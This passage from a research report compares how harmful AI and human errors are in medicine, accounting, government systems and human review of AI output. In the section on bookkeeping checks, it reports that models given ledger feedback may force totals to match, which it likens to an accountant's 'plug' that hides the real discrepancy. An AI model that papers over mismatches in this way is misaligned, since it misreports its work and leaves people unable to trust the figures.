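A smaller experiment in Singapore found a similar benefit, except for dosing errors. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, hid 91 prescribing errors in 40 invented cases. An expert panel judged that 29 of the errors could cause serious harm. Working alone, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 52% of these serious errors. Pharmacists working with it caught 66%, about one and a half times as many as pharmacists without it. For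 inappropriate dosing, however, the pharmacists' accuracy fell from 52% without the model to 43% with it. Only six pharmacists took part, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

A second AI model can also serve as the check. In the NOHARM tests, having a different model review an answer worked better than having the same model review its own, by an average of 2.6 percentage points. We would expect this if errors are correlated, so that a model reviewing its own answer tends to repeat the mistakes it made.

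### Young doctors and older models in Kenya

The result most favourable to AI comes from Kenya. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, used 507 written cases that nurses had based on their own work. Doctors and five models, all from 2025 or earlier, answered the nurses' questions. Pairs of experienced family physicians then graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told who had written them. Higher scores are better:

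| | Doctors | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Little harm if the advice is wrong | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The doctors did worse on both the extent and the likelihood of harm. They also did much worse on omissions, which is the opposite of what the hospital record studies found.

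Some features of the study made this result more likely. More than half of the 51 doctors had less than a year's experience. They wrote by hand, and the researchers told them to advise a nurse as they would at work. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare and use local guidelines where appropriate. A doctor can reasonably leave out steps that a trained nurse already knows, but the graders may have counted these as omissions.

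The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks were not equivalent. But they removed 231 poor or incomplete answers by doctors before choosing the sample, which raised the doctors' average. Junior doctors are also the right human baseline for many Kenyan clinics, because they often give this kind of advice there.

### Why the results disagree

Answer length probably explains much of the disagreement about omissions. In Kenya, the typical doctor's answer was 100 words, while the models' typical answers ranged from 377 to 1,015 words. In the American and Dutch hospitals, the models wrote more concisely than the doctors. In all three studies, whoever wrote more concisely also left out more, so none of them shows that omission is a natural weakness of either doctors or AI. Asking general models for more complete advice also improved their scores on NOHARM.

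"Omission" also means different things in these studies. In a hospital record, it means leaving out a fact that is already in the notes, such as an abnormal scan, while in a written case it means failing to suggest something useful. A model can be good at suggesting standard tests, which requires medical knowledge, and still be bad at summarising records, which requires judging which of several hundred facts the next doctor will need.

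Newer models don't explain why AI did better in one kind of study than in the other. The models in the Kenyan study beat the doctors despite being older than GPT-5.1, which made about 1.7 times as many errors as doctors in China. The much older GPT-4 Turbo made about 1.6 times as many errors as doctors, but the hospitals and documents were different, so this doesn't prove that models have failed to improve at summarising. When systems were tested on the same NOHARM cases, the worst made potentially severe errors in more than eight times as many cases as the best.

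The human baselines also differed. Senior physicians who had seen the patients wrote the Chinese records, whereas the Kenyan doctors were mostly beginners answering questions about people they had never met. The same model could therefore look dangerous compared with the Chinese physicians and safe compared with the Kenyan doctors.

Hiding who wrote each answer helps only if graders can't guess. Kenyan graders could probably tell a 1,000-word essay from a doctor's short note, and Williams and colleagues admit that abbreviations may have revealed which answers came from doctors. Graders also disagree with each other. In Kenya, agreement between pairs of graders was mostly slight to moderate, and on some questions no better than chance. When their scores differed by one point, the researchers kept the lower one. A difference of more than a point in average harm is hard to attribute to this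 disagreement alone, but small differences between individual models mean little.

### Hallucination rates and clinical risk

Many studies evaluate medical AI by its hallucination rate, the share of answers that contain something unsupported. This rate doesn't measure severity, so an invented journal article counts the same as an invented treatment.

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which included something that doesn't exist, such as a fictitious brand of brace. They then sorted the hallucinations by severity, based on what a dentist who believed them might do. An invented treatment protocol could change a patient's care, an invented appliance could waste time and money, and a reference that nobody can find makes the answer harder to check.

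Of the 500 answers, 89.8% contained a hallucination, but only 13.0% contained an error that could change treatment. Hallucination rates ranged from 73% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 100% for Meta's Llama 3.3, while rates of errors that could change treatment ranged only from 10% to 16%. With 100 questions per model, the study was too small to show reliably whether that 6-point difference was real.

Much of the large gap came from references. Llama gave an average of 10.8 per answer, and the researchers could not find 48.9% of them. Claude gave an average of 3.0, and they could not find 15.8%. Choosing between the two models by hallucination rate would therefore mostly mean choosing the one that cites fewer papers.

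The 89.8% rate includes 78 answers that counted as hallucinated only because the automatic check of a reference had failed. Without them, the rate is 74.2%.

The 13.0% isn't a rate for ordinary use either, because errors that could change treatment appeared in 26.7% of answers to questions with a false premise but in only 1.8% of answers to the others. The scoring rules explain part of this difference, because they could detect an invented protocol only when the question contained something invented. No dentists answered the same questions, and Allaf and Ozcan defined the severity levels themselves. When they tried other definitions, the hallucination rate was still between 2.1 and 7.9 times the rate of errors that could change treatment.

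A hallucination rate can make a system look safer than it is, because advice can be harmful even when every drug and disease it names is real. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a language model called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes during a visit. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024. Reviewers found hallucinations in 3.4% of visits and actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%, so more than half of the visits with harmful recommendations had no hallucination.

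The same review found that in 8.0% of visits, the clinician's final notes had fully removed a risk present in the first version. The tool's harmful advice was about as common as these corrections. But the two figures can't simply be subtracted, because a clinician can ignore harmful advice, and some corrections may have prevented much more harm than others.

### Trials with real patients

Two later studies at Penda tested whether the tool helped in practice. Both used GPT-4o, which newer models have long since replaced. The tool stayed in the background unless it found a problem, and a red alert forced the clinician to read its warning before continuing. Clinicians still made every decision, so the studies compare clinicians with and without AI support and can't show what the model would have done alone.

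*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares clinicians with and without an AI tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians reviewed a selection of the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Several of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, or at Penda Health, which runs the clinics.

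In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Judging from the study's figures, reviewers found a treatment error in roughly half of the visits without the tool. Since so few patients reported not feeling better, most of the errors that reviewers find on paper probably do little visible harm, at least in the short term.

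In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group, but the two groups had different shares of patients from each clinic. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, though the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase.

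There were 14 hospitalisations or deaths in the AI group and 17 in the other group. An independent review attributed none of them to the tool. This is reassuring about common harms, but the trial was too small to assess rare ones. The researchers cite calculations that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients.

The trial also tested how well clinicians filter the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert and judged 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Review by clinicians may therefore stop some bad advice, but it also stops a lot of good advice.

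Written cases can't measure any of this filtering. They also begin after someone has decided what to write down. A doctor has to notice that a child is breathing too fast or ask the question that reveals an allergy, and an error at that stage never appears in the case. If the notes are wrong, a model and a reviewer can agree on a plan that is bad for the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, designed a study at two Nigerian clinics to avoid this problem. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic then saw the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. Laboratory tests checked for common diseases.

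A written case also can't show what happens after an error. A pharmacist may query a dangerous prescription, a patient may ignore bad advice, and a missed infection may clear up by itself. But an omission that a reviewer grades as mild may be fatal because nobody sees the patient again. The harm grades in these studies are expert guesses about what would happen next. They are good enough to compare a doctor's errors with a model's when the same reviewers grade both, but they can't be converted into a number of injured patients.

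## Miscalculation in tests and public cases

The harm grades in medical studies are partly guesswork, but anyone can work out the size of a calculation error. The harm from a $900 payroll underpayment, however, still depends on how much the employee has in the bank and how quickly somebody corrects the error.

In 2026, leading AI models rarely get arithmetic wrong, but in long bookkeeping tasks they often choose the wrong input or rule. Experienced accountants seem to do much better on hard tasks of this kind. But the most harmful miscalculations described here came from people and ordinary software, and institutions made the harm far worse by defending the wrong figures.

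### How a language model gets a figure

A model can predict the digits of an answer just as it predicts words, and a mistake in a single digit can cause a small or a large error. For example, 4,817 × 392 is 1,888,264. A model might drop the last digit and write 188,826, which is about ten times too small. It might instead write 1,888,265, which is close enough for almost any purpose. The first error is more than a million times as large as the second.

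A model can also write out its steps. To multiply 4,817 by 392, it can work out 4,817 × 400 (1,926,800) and subtract 4,817 × 8 (38,536). It is less likely to make a mistake in several easy steps than in one hard one, but a mistake in an early step carries through to the end.

A model calculates most reliably by writing a short program and running it. The arithmetic is then practically perfect, but the answer will still be wrong if the model used last year's tax rate or added a discount that it should have subtracted.

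When accounts don't balance, a person or a model can invent a figure, which accountants call a plug, to close the gap. The accounts then appear correct, so nobody looks for the cause. A $312 plug may hide a $312 typing error, or it may hide a missing payment of $50,312 and an unrelated $50,000 error in the opposite direction.

Chatbots are mostly no longer bad at arithmetic. In 2025, five leading chatbots answered only 45% to 63% of 500 everyday calculation problems correctly, and about a third of their errors were plain calculation mistakes. Models now solve research problems, such as the nine open problems in the test by Khaitan and colleagues. It is still uncertain how well they do long, dull work with real records.

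### Tests of bookkeeping and tax returns

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end accounting tasks set in ten invented companies. A typical task required the model to find and read seven or eight files. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, with an average of 13.7 yes-or-no items.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the items, but it got everything right in only 9.5% of its attempts. Newer models have since come out. Every item counts equally, whether it concerns a label or a large sum, so these figures measure the errors' frequency, not their severity.

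The researchers also classified 74 failures by the three best models. None came from misusing software tools, and the largest group of reasoning errors, 22 of the 74, didn't involve numbers. The models often found the right documents and calculated the right intermediate figures but then applied the wrong rule. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a report by a charity's programme director as written permission from a donor, and released $15,000 that the charity was not yet free to spend.

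The failure rates are probably much higher than a company would see in ordinary bookkeeping, because Benchek and colleagues chose hard tasks. Leading models had scored consistently high on the original 599 tasks, so the researchers kept only the companies whose tasks were hardest for the models.

Accountants seem to do far better on the same tasks. Independent experts solved 20 of them from scratch, and their answers differed from the reference answers on 3 of 276 items, or 1.1%. Claude Fable 5 missed 43.6% of the items across all the tasks. However, the experts were checking the quality of the test, and 20 tasks are too few for a precise human baseline. A typical bookkeeper may also be less skilled than these experts.

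On simpler work, AI systems may do better than people. Digits' *Frontier Models Now Beat Human Accountants* describes a test in which leading models and outsourced human accountants sorted the same 2,000 transactions from four businesses. An independent panel of accountants set the correct answers, and the models were more accurate. Digits sells accounting software and entered its own product, so it has an interest in the result. Outsourced accountants may also be easier to beat than an in-house bookkeeper who knows what each supplier sells.

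Still, the result is plausible. ERP News reports that in tests by another vendor, DualEntry, models were over 90% accurate at sorting transactions and writing journal entries, but did much worse at closing the books for a month. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting* (2026) reports that no model had scored above 85% overall by August 2026. It adds that getting the remaining sixth wrong is rarely harmless in accounting, but an accuracy score doesn't measure harm.

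For *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the company Column Tax gave leading models of mid-2025 all the information needed to complete 51 fairly simple American tax returns. The best model calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. This figure doesn't show how large the errors in the incorrect returns were.

The company Penrose measured the size of models' errors by giving them a year of financial data from a real software business and comparing their balances with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month but did worse as the year went on. An error of 1% on a $2 million balance is $20,000, which could be serious or negligible depending on how the business uses the figure.

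Some tests can't reveal human mistakes because they use human work as the answer key. *Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) grades models against the entries that seven real organisations posted in their ledgers. If an accountant made an error in one of those entries, a model that gave the correct entry would lose marks.

### How small errors compound, and how checks stop them

One reason for the decline over the year may be that later balances build on earlier ones. Suppose a job has 100 steps, the chance of getting each one right is p, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Then:

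chance of a clean run = p¹⁰⁰

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time makes one error per 100-step run on average, and only about 37% of its runs have no errors. At 99.9% accuracy per step, about 90% of runs have no errors.

Accountants have long dealt with this by *reconciliation*, which means comparing two records that should agree, such as a company's ledger and its bank statement, and tracking down any difference. Suppose reconciliation catches 90% of errors and someone corrects them properly. At 99% accuracy, errors then survive in only 0.1% of steps:

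| Steps right the first time | Clean runs without a check | Clean runs with a check that catches 90% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |
| 99% | 37% | 90% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 61% |

With this check, a worker who is right 99% of the time does as well as an unchecked worker who is right 99.9% of the time. This is true of both people and models, so a fair comparison has to give both the same check.

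If the errors are correlated, more runs finish without a mistake, but the faulty runs contain more mistakes. The formula also doesn't measure the size of the errors, so a faulty run could be wrong by one dollar or a million.

There is good evidence that such checks help models. *FinBalance* (2026) tested six models on 710 sets of invented company records, and the best model produced an exactly correct balance sheet 46% of the time. Models sometimes recorded the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrongly. When ordinary ledger software calculated the totals and showed the models how far off they were, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

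However, the same feedback made smaller models 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the records. This may be because a model concentrates on making the totals match once the feedback shows that they don't, which is also how a plug comes about.

Reconciling two records can't catch an error that both share. In a practice task published by Benchek and colleagues, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of fees for outside lawyers as an ordinary expense instead of as costs advanced for a client. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 compared two records of client advances, found that both showed $0.00 and concluded that they agreed. It recommended relabelling $2,950 of other costs but making no change to the accounts. The $23,500 was missing from both records, and the model had not opened the document that showed the omission.

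Repeating the work is a weaker check when a model tends to fail on the same tasks each time, as Claude Fable 5 did. If each of its attempts had an independent 9.5% chance of being fully right, eight attempts would solve about 55% of the tasks at least once. It solved only 20.1%.

### Spreadsheets and tenfold doses

In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people who built spreadsheets alone made mistakes in an average of 3.9% of cells. At that rate, if errors are independent, a result that depends on a chain of 20 cells has a 55% chance of containing at least one error.

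Audits of spreadsheets in real use found errors in 24% of the 367 examined, but the older audits used methods that missed most errors. More recent audits found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. ZME Science's *Your spreadsheets probably suck* reports 94%, from a review of 35 years of research. Researchers don't choose the spreadsheets at random, so the 94% may not apply to spreadsheets in general.

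The research is much weaker on severity. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* found that researchers had studied the impact of errors less than any other topic it covered. It notes that a 1% error could be devastating in one spreadsheet and a 10% error inconsequential in another. Research on AI bookkeeping has a similar gap.

In one very costly human case, JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on complex credit trades in 2012. The bank had introduced a new model to estimate how much the trades might lose in a day. The model ran on spreadsheets, into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved the result. For a rate that rose from 2% to 3%, the formula gave 20% instead of 40%.

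JPMorgan's own investigation concluded that this error probably made the trades look less risky than they were. The error didn't cause the whole loss, because traders chose the positions and managers had other warnings. The formula would have done as much harm if a language model had written it, because the harm came from the bank's reliance on the result.

In medicine, a misplaced decimal point can harm a patient. Doherty and McDonnell (2012), in *Tenfold Medication Errors*, found 252 reports of doses that were ten times too large or too small over five years at a children's hospital. Of these errors, 22 (about 9%) harmed a patient. Common causes were wrong calculations, misplaced decimal points and confusion over zeros. The study counted only errors that staff noticed and reported, so the true number was probably higher, and the share that caused harm may have been different.

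Most reported tenfold dosing errors in children end without injury. A nurse or pharmacist may notice the dose, or the child may tolerate it. The same checks could catch an AI system's error if the hospital kept them, but the pharmacists in the Singapore experiment were less accurate on dosing when they worked with a language model.

### Robodebt

The Australian government's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts with a formula that was wrong for many of the people it was used on. The software applied a rule that officials had chosen, not a learning model, and it probably did the sums correctly.

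The rule was income averaging. The government spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, compared the result with what the person had reported while receiving benefits, and treated the difference as undeclared income.

Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly reports no income for the 13 fortnights on benefits. The yearly income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. If every dollar earned reduced the benefit by 50 cents, the software would calculate a debt of A$6,500, although the person owed nothing.

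The error would have been small for someone with steady earnings all year, but many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Professor Peter Whiteford, who analysed the data for the official inquiry, writes in Austaxpolicy that students were particularly likely to be affected because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Whiteford had warned about averaging in 2017 and thought at the time that the government could not possibly have done it.

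*Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for a royal commission into Robodebt, estimated that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or about A$4,000 each. The government has since put the number of victims at more than 500,000, in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Robodebt's severity as a mistake depends on whether it is counted as one enormous error or as several hundred thousand moderate ones.

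A clerk who averaged incomes by hand might have noticed that a claimant had been unemployed for half the year, but because the process was automated, one bad rule affected hundreds of thousands of people.

Criticism of the Robodebt scheme was already heavy by the end of 2016, but the government didn't stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019, according to a summary of the royal commission's report. In 2020 it decided to reduce every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to get them reviewed, and that governments make the rules and algorithms available to independent experts. Both safeguards would be just as useful for decisions by a language model, though a model is harder for an expert to inspect than a rule about averaging.

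### Horizon

The UK Post Office introduced the Horizon accounting system in its branches from 1999. Postmasters, who ran the branches, were liable under their contracts for money that went missing. Faults in the software sometimes caused Horizon to show losses that had never happened.

A false loss could arise without any cash leaving the branch. For example, if a system recorded one £5,000 cash delivery twice, its records would show £10,000 in the safe, and a postmaster who counted the money would find £5,000 "missing". This reconciliation check would correctly detect a mismatch, but a mismatch can't be used to tell which record is wrong, and the Post Office assumed it was the postmaster's.

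The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software, knew before it was introduced that it could produce false data. Postmasters began to complain almost as soon as they had it. Senior people at the Post Office knew or should have known about the errors, but the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and used the figures to prosecute people.

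The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on evidence from Horizon. Another 50 to 60 people or more were prosecuted but not convicted. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry reported. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false losses. Williams could not determine definitively whether the losses led to these deaths, but considers it a real possibility.

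The amounts of money are a poor guide to the harm postmasters suffered. Some had to repay tens or hundreds of pounds, while others went to prison, went bankrupt or became seriously ill. A false loss of a few thousand pounds would have been a minor accounting error if the Post Office had investigated it properly, but it was catastrophic for the postmaster when the Post Office treated it as proof of theft.

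The shared software should have made the faults easier to find. One postmaster with an unexplained loss might be careless or dishonest, but similar complaints from many branches are evidence of a fault in the system they all use. But to see this, someone has to collect the complaints and seriously consider that the computer may be wrong.

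## How people notice and judge AI mistakes in experiments

As in the Horizon case, the harm from an AI mistake depends partly on how readily people question a machine's output. Researchers test this by planting mistakes in AI output and counting how many of them people catch.

In recent experiments, people missed a large share of planted AI errors, even when they were experts or had been trained to use AI. But hardly any of these experiments measured how many similar errors people miss in each other's work. In some surveys, people said they would tolerate fewer errors from AI than from a person, but this doesn't show that AI errors do more harm.

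### How many planted errors people catch

*EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. The researchers introduced errors of two to four points into some of its ratings, and experts then reviewed them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the wrong ratings and 10% of the correct ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors, 41% of the three-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors.

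People catch large errors more often than small ones, but this only slightly lowers the average severity of the errors they miss. Suppose a system makes 100 errors of each of three sizes, averaging three points. At these rates, experts would catch 42% of the 300 errors, and the 175 they missed would average 2.85 points.

The work it takes to reject an AI suggestion also affects whether people accept it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 Americans check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Participants were more likely to accept wrong figures when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A bonus for good performance made no consistent difference.

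Attitude to AI was the best predictor of performance. People who had expressed scepticism in a survey at least a week earlier caught errors more reliably than those who liked automation. A company may therefore catch more errors if it asks sceptics, rather than its keenest AI users, to check AI output.

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. This is a poor way to find errors, since Llama 3.3 gave many references in the orthodontics test and the researchers could not locate nearly half of them.

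### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an example from a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. In the trial, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

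Half the physicians received six unaltered recommendations, and the other half received the same six after the researchers had put errors into three of them. The first group scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the second scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group scored about 28 points lower on the cases with errors.

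An earlier experiment found an even larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

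These results are alarming, and they are good evidence that wrong advice causes doctors to make mistakes. But neither experiment included a group that got the same wrong advice from a senior colleague, and junior doctors defer to their seniors too. The experiments therefore can't show that wrong advice from a machine misleads doctors more than wrong advice from a person.

Relying on AI can also reduce errors overall. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran experiments in which 1,372 people solved puzzles whose obvious answer is usually wrong. Participants could ask an AI assistant for help, and hidden instructions made its answers either right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the assistant raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were right and lowered it by 15 points when they were wrong.

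If those two effects stayed the same however often the assistant was right, people would do better with it than without it as long as it was right more than 37.5% of the time:

15 ÷ (25 + 15) = 37.5%

This treats every error as equally harmful. If the errors that the assistant caused did five times as much harm as the ones it prevented, it would have to be right 75% of the time. Experiments with puzzles can't measure that ratio.

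People are also bad at telling when AI has misled them. Using the assistant made Shaw and Nave's participants more confident, even after errors. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports a similar problem among 185 medical students. AI made 65 of them more accurate and 26 less accurate, and both groups reported more influence from AI than the remaining students did. They noticed the influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it had helped.

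In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half the participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty AI advice, compared with 20% for the other participants, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses alone had little effect, so the feedback may explain most of the difference. Immediate feedback is rare in real jobs, because people usually ask an AI system when nobody already has the right answer.

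Another remedy is to have other AI models rate the advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw the model's general accuracy score and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The method should work less well on natural errors that the models share, because the light may be green for a wrong answer.

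### One suggestion or several arguments

The way an AI system presents wrong advice can strongly affect how well users resist it. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, studied people reporting illegal posts on social media. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, users must explain in their report why the content is illegal. The experiment's reporting form included a question about which law the post broke, which is hard to answer without legal training.

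In one experiment, researchers showed 450 people in Germany an invented feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal. A third of the participants had no AI help. Another third saw one suggested law with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with no suggestion. For participants with AI help, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other. Both forms of help favoured the same wrong law, so only the presentation differed.

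| Form of help | Correct choices when the AI was right | Correct choices when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One suggestion | 86.7% | 46.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance, but the 4.7-point difference when it was right could easily be. Even if both differences are real, the single suggestion gives better results overall only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. Decisions with the single suggestion were somewhat faster, though, taking a median of 204 seconds compared with 236.

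Accuracy fell most when the AI favoured a law closely related to the right one, and least when it favoured an irrelevant one. People who read the output before acting on it may therefore catch a bizarre error but miss a plausible one.

Choosing the right law more often did not make people's actions milder. When the AI favoured a law that was too broad, 91.7% of those who saw arguments chose a severe measure, such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion. That difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign that the arguments reduced this kind of harm.

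### Whether people check human work more carefully

People may be less careful when they think a mistake comes from a person. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. All participants saw comments from the same collection, but the researchers varied what they said about the author.

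| Stated author | Average rating of the faulty comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None given | 2.40 |

Participants rated sound comments similarly whatever the label, but they rated faulty comments as much more logical when they believed a person had written them. Since the ratings for the "AI" label and for no label were close, the human label seems to have made people less critical, and the AI label did little to make them more critical. Participants who saw either label also finished about three minutes sooner than those who saw none.

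Differences between the tasks may explain why this seems to contradict the research on automation bias. The physicians needed a diagnosis and the AI offered one, whereas Nahar and colleagues' participants had just read an introduction to fallacies and were looking for flaws. People probably also expect more from a medical AI system than from an AI comment on a news site. Whether a mistake does more harm when it comes from AI may therefore depend on whether the reader is looking for help or for errors.

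The experiment isolates the effect of the label, because all the comments really came from people who had used AI assistance. It can't show whether AI systems' mistakes are harder to notice than people's.

### Algorithm aversion

Research on how people judge machines' mistakes often starts from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). Participants chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical model or a person. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, errors included, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. *Algorithm aversion* now means the tendency to lose faith in a machine faster than in a human who makes similar mistakes.

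Distrust of AI is far from universal. Nahar and colleagues cite research in which people relied on AI advice or even preferred it to human advice, particularly when they thought the AI was more capable. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) lists several conditions that affect reliance, including whether a task seems objective, whether people can override the result, and whether researchers describe the algorithm as a novice or an expert. Beck and colleagues add that experience can reduce this distrust.

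Anthis and colleagues tested whether people react more strongly when AI fails at something easy. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts had failed, on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. Under the rules, participants did best by bidding exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

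Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate in the examples would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants were cautious from the start, but they don't seem to have abandoned the tool after a few mistakes. Four more errors lowered their bids by only 6 cents, when the change in the success rate would have justified a drop of 20. The low bids may have been sensible, since participants had to write their own instructions for the tool.

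People bid an average of 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. The researchers had expected a larger effect, because earlier studies had found that people think a system is less accurate if it fails at something easy. Answers to a survey question in the new experiment showed a small effect of that kind, so people may think worse of such a tool without using it much less. The experiment had no human helper who made the same mistakes, so it doesn't show whether people would have forgiven a person more easily.

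### How serious a mistake feels

People's reactions to a mistake are poor evidence of how much harm it does. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people about three chatbot mistakes: stereotyped career advice to a girl, an invented citation and a wrong time for a reservation. Participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they agreed that each mistake would make them angry and put them off using the chatbot again. The average ratings were 3.27 for the stereotyped advice, 3.69 for the citation and 3.43 for the reservation, and the differences could be due to chance.

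The researchers call this a severity reaction, but it measures annoyance and avoidance. In all three stories, the user noticed the mistake at once and the chatbot corrected it, so the mistakes did almost no harm. An invented citation would matter much more in a court filing, and a wrong time would matter much more for an operation than for a dinner.

The same harm can also feel different depending on who caused it. In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, every participant considered a missed cancer devastating, but they accepted the mistake much more readily from a radiologist than from AI because they thought people naturally make mistakes and expected technology to work.

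The most harmful errors may produce no reaction. A physician who unknowingly accepts a wrong diagnosis, for example, is not angry about it. Perceived severity covers only the mistakes that people notice, which are often the ones they can still correct. It still has practical effects, since anger may lead people to check more carefully or to reject a useful system.

### What error rate people would accept

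In 2022, a new AI program for assessing knee osteoarthritis from X-rays misclassified its first patient in a Copenhagen radiology department. After this mistake, Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked their colleagues what error rates they would accept from people and from AI on this task. The average answers from 44 staff members were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI.

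The actual error rates were about the same, at 10% to 14% for people in earlier research and 13% for the program. The program's rate was therefore far above its limit, while human readers were roughly within theirs.

The survey was small and informal. The researchers excluded one person who would have accepted a 30% error rate from people and 80% from AI. Including their answers would have reduced the gap from 4.5 percentage points to about 3.3.

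A much larger survey, reported in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring* (Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner, 2021), found no general double standard between algorithms and human experts. A representative sample of 3,086 people in Germany expected algorithms to be wrong in about 20% to 30% of cases but would accept only 5% to 7%. Their answers about human experts were not consistently different. People over 29 would accept one or two more errors per 100 from an expert than from an algorithm, while younger people would accept about four more from the algorithm.

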